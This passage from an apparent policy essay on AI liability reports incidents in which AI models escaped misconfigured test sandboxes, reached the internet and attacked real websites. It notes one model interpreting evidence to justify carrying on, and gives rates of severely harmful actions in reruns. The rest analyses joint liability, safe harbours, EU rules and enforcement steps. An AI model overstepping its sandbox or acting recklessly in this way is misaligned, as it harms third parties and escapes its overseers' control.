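Other customers' experience strengthens the case against Irregular. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that a misconfigured Irregular environment had also let its models reach the internet, where one attacked a real website. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* identified GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. Meta disclosed a similar breach. Since three developers had the same problem with one contractor, the contractor's set-up is the most likely common cause. But any of the three could have found the open connection by testing for it.

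In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but in a later assessment it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. On these findings, some of the fault lies with the model, which Anthropic trained, and not only with the test environment, which Irregular built.

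The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that Anthropic's first search had missed. The company still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. The incidents therefore required both Irregular's error and the model's reckless actions, and it would be wrong to blame either company for the whole loss.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in the answer. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that Irregular had implied three incompatible causes for the shared name: a flawed process, an unavoidable limitation, and a website that appeared after it designed the test. The last would partly excuse Irregular, but the first would not. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs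 and who was responsible for reading them. He complained that the company had not answered when he first asked.

An outside investigation could settle some questions of fault. Anthropic has agreed to one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants such inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether training caused the misconduct. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from the hacking inquiry and concerned the company's use of AI in research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

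Fault would be easier to divide if one party had knowingly taken the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute was responsible for connecting the model, but Anthropic was still responsible for how it had trained the model.

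Hiring a contractor would not necessarily protect a developer from liability. American law usually holds independent contractors liable for their own negligence, but a company that commissions inherently dangerous work can be liable as well. Letting a model practise hacking without its safeguards could plausibly count as inherently dangerous. If it did not, a developer could limit its liability by giving its riskiest tests to a contractor with little money.

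### Several and joint liability

A regulator can set each company's fine separately. It can fine a developer for skipping an assessment and a provider for ignoring warnings, and the two fines need not add up to a set total. Compensation, by contrast, starts from a fixed loss, so whatever one party doesn't pay must come from another or stay with the victims.

Suppose an unassessed model causes $1 billion of harm, and a court finds the developer 80% at fault and the compute provider 20%. The developer has only $200 million, while the provider can pay any amount. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. The developer owes $800 million but pays $200 million, and the provider pays the $200 million it owes, so the victims recover $400 million.

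Under joint and several liability, the victims can claim the whole loss from either company. They recover $1 billion, but the provider pays $800 million, four times its share. It has a right to reclaim the extra $600 million from the developer, but the developer has nothing left. A legislature could also compromise, for example by capping the provider's payment at twice its share.

| Rule | Developer pays | Provider pays | Victims recover |
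|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Joint liability, capped at twice the provider's share | $200 million | $400 million | $600 million |
| Joint and several liability | $200 million | $800 million | $1 billion |

American states already mix these rules. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its share of damages for pain and suffering. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on defendants who are more than 50% at fault, so the provider in this example would owe only its $200 million share.

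Joint liability is better for victims, who had no say in the computing contract. It also gives the provider a reason to check whether its customers can pay for the harm they might cause. But it may make the provider refuse too many lawful customers. Take the earlier group of 100 customers, and assume that serving a violator leads to one of these bills 40% of the time. With a $50 million margin and a $200 million bill, the provider refuses customers it thinks are more than 62.5% likely to be violators. It therefore refuses five customers, only one of them lawful. An $800 million bill lowers the threshold to about 16%, and the provider refuses 15 customers, nine of them lawful.

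On these numbers, the $400 million cap leads the provider to refuse the same five customers as under several liability, while the victims recover another $200 million. A different mix of customers could change that result, but the example shows that lawmakers don't have to choose between the two extremes.

How much the provider owes should also depend on the evidence about its conduct. American courts have long held people who act together each liable for the whole loss, which makes sense for a complicit provider. It could have prevented the harm by declining to take part, and it has little reason to object to covering a bankrupt developer's share. A careless provider has a better case for limiting what it owes. A provider that the developer deceived despite proper checks should owe nothing, even if that leaves the victims with only $200 million. Compulsory insurance for developers would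 be a fairer way to cover the rest of the loss.

### Safe harbours and indemnities

A safe harbour is a legal protection for companies that meet specified conditions. For a compute provider, the conditions could include verifying who owns the customer, obtaining a certificate before a large run, keeping the usage records, and reporting warning signs within a few days. A provider that did all this would escape penalties for its customer's breach. It would then have more reason to check a slightly suspicious customer than to refuse it, because it could accept the customer without risking a fine if its judgement turned out to be wrong.

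Copyright law shows how a company can lose this protection. American internet providers can avoid damages for their customers' piracy if they meet certain conditions, including enforcing a policy of cutting off repeat offenders. In 2018 an appeals court ruled that Cox Communications had lost its safe harbour. Cox had a written policy, but its staff routinely reactivated accounts soon after closing them, and later mostly stopped closing them. Employees had discussed this in emails, and similar emails could show whether a compute provider was deceived or complicit.

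Compute providers also need protection from lawsuits by customers they report. American banks have this protection when they report suspicious transactions. Without it, a provider that reported a $300 million training run could face a claim for breach of confidence from the developer, so it might choose not to report.

The main risk is that providers meet the conditions only on paper, for instance by accepting a certificate from a lenient assessor. The law should therefore withdraw the safe harbour from any provider that knew the certificate was false or had an obvious reason to doubt it. This brings back some of the argument about what the provider knew, but only where there is evidence of a warning.

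Contracts can also divide the cost, but an indemnity clause binds only the developer and the provider, so victims and regulators can still pursue the provider. In the $1 billion example, the indemnity would be worthless because the developer's $200 million has already gone to the victims. The provider would need security before the run begins, such as a bank guarantee or a promise from the developer's parent company. If no bank will guarantee the developer, the provider has reason to doubt that the developer could pay.

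An indemnity suits a deceived provider, which would otherwise pay for someone else's lie, much better than a careless one. A provider that can pass on its whole fine has little reason to read its own alerts, so courts or legislatures could refuse to enforce indemnities for fines that result from a provider's own neglect. The contract is still useful evidence in these cases, because a developer's signed statement that it had assessed the model shows what the provider was told.

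### When the developer is abroad

A regulator may be unable to collect money or documents from a developer with no office in its territory. The EU's AI Act therefore requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they sell there. Some open-source models are exempt. The representative must check that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keep copies for ten years, and answer the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

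This gives the AI Office somebody nearby to question, but does little to help it collect a fine. The fines in Article 101 apply to developers, not their representatives. A developer could appoint a small firm with few assets, whose strongest response to a breach would be to resign.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product from outside the EU claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, as well as the manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so injured people need to prove only that the product was defective and caused their harm. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can owe the full amount.

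An importer may be hard to identify when a developer sells access to its model directly over the internet. The developer's representative under the AI Act might be the easiest party to sue, but no court has decided whether being appointed under that Act is enough to make the representative liable. Also, only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, mainly for injuries and for damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July attack.

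The Directive also requires a court to presume that a company's product was defective if the company disobeys a court order to disclose relevant documents, though the company can try to rebut this. Like the rule that treats a refused inspection as a sign of guilt, the presumption stops a defendant from gaining an advantage by being the only party that holds the proof.

There is a case for holding an importer liable for a foreign developer's mistake, though it may seem harsh. Unlike an injured customer, the importer chose to bring the product in, earns money from it, and can demand insurance or a guarantee before signing. It can also reclaim its payment from the developer if it can reach the developer's assets.

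### When someone modifies the model

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $100 million at the invented case's prices. If the company can't find out how much computing the original used, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold, or about $10 million of computing at the same prices.

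This rule leaves out cheap but dangerous changes. Someone might remove a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars and stay far below either limit. California's vetoed SB 1047 used an absolute limit instead. A modifier would have taken over the developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer would have had to guard against harm from modified versions as well as its own. That would have given the developer a strong reason to make its safeguards hard to remove, but also made publishing a model much riskier.

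Under the Product Liability Directive, liability for a change depends on its effect rather than its cost. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A change can be substantial if it creates a new hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed. A hospital software company that retrained a model to recommend drug doses would therefore be liable for bad recommendations caused by the retraining, but might not be liable for a security flaw that was already there.

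The company that made the last change should not bear all the responsibility. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a researcher describes a mathematical model of a developer and a company that adapts its product. If only the adapting company must meet a weak safety standard, the developer can reduce its safety effort by more than the adapting company adds, making the product less safe than it would be without regulation. Well-chosen standards for both companies can prevent this and sometimes leave both better off. The result is theoretical and does not cover compute providers, but it supports holding the adapting company responsible for its changes and the developer responsible for what it could have foreseen.

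### An order of enforcement

A government can use these findings to decide whom to act against at each stage. In the invented case, country A would act first against the developer, because only the developer can do the missing assessment, and then against the others as necessary.

| Step | Trigger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer | Evidence of a run above the threshold with no assessment | Written reasons and seven days to reply |
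| Stop order to the developer | No reply, or a reply that doesn't show an assessment | The order covers one run and lapses after 14 days unless a judge renews it |
| Cut-off through the provider | The developer disobeys the stop order | The order names the machines, and the provider is immune from claims for obeying it |
| Fines | An investigation finds fault | A separate finding, hearing and right of appeal for each company |
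| Measures against country H | H has the evidence and the power to act, but does nothing for 30 days | Several states must approve, and a named act by H ends the measures |

Suppose the provider reports the run on day 20 of 100. Before contacting the developer, A should tell the provider to preserve its records. If the developer ignores both the notice and the stop order, the provider could suspend the run around day 30, when 70% of the work remains. Although the developer could restart the run later, a wrongful 14-day stop would waste $42 million of computing, at $3 million a day, and delay about $50 million of sales.

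If the provider has no business in country A, only host country H can compel it to suspend the run. A can therefore take measures against H only after H has refused a specific request for help, and can withdraw them when H orders the suspension. The requirement that several states approve follows Baker and colleagues' suggestion that no single party should control enforcement.

If the provider can't isolate the run, the last resort is to switch off the whole site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from one point. They assess only whether it is technically possible, not the legal or political obstacles. Every other customer on the site would lose service too, so ordering a shutdown should require evidence of imminent and serious harm.

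The fines would vary with fault. The developer would owe $2 billion, or as much of it as it could pay. A provider that had made its checks but was deceived would owe nothing. A careless provider would owe $250 million, the amount calculated earlier to avoid excessive refusals. A complicit provider would need a much larger fine, because it could gain up to $550 million from its $50 million margin and a payment of up to $500 million from the developer for cooperating. At a 40% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed about $1.4 billion to make every such offer unattractive. If the developer is state-backed, its government may pay the fine, so A would have to rely more on measures against that government.

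A serious objection to this order is that it warns the developer. Within the seven days allowed for a reply, the developer could copy its half-trained model and move it elsewhere for $60 million. The developer would need about 29,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner. The order would also be too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, so the attack would have ended before a reply was due.

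Country A could deal with this by letting regulators issue the notice, the stop order and the cut-off together when delay would cause serious harm. But officials would be tempted to treat ordinary cases as emergencies, and the 90-minute deadline Anthropic received in June shows how little time a company might have to object. Prompt review by a judge would limit this abuse, but the company would already have lost some business. Even an immediate order might fail against a state-backed developer, because the officials who would carry it out work for the government that wants the run to finish.
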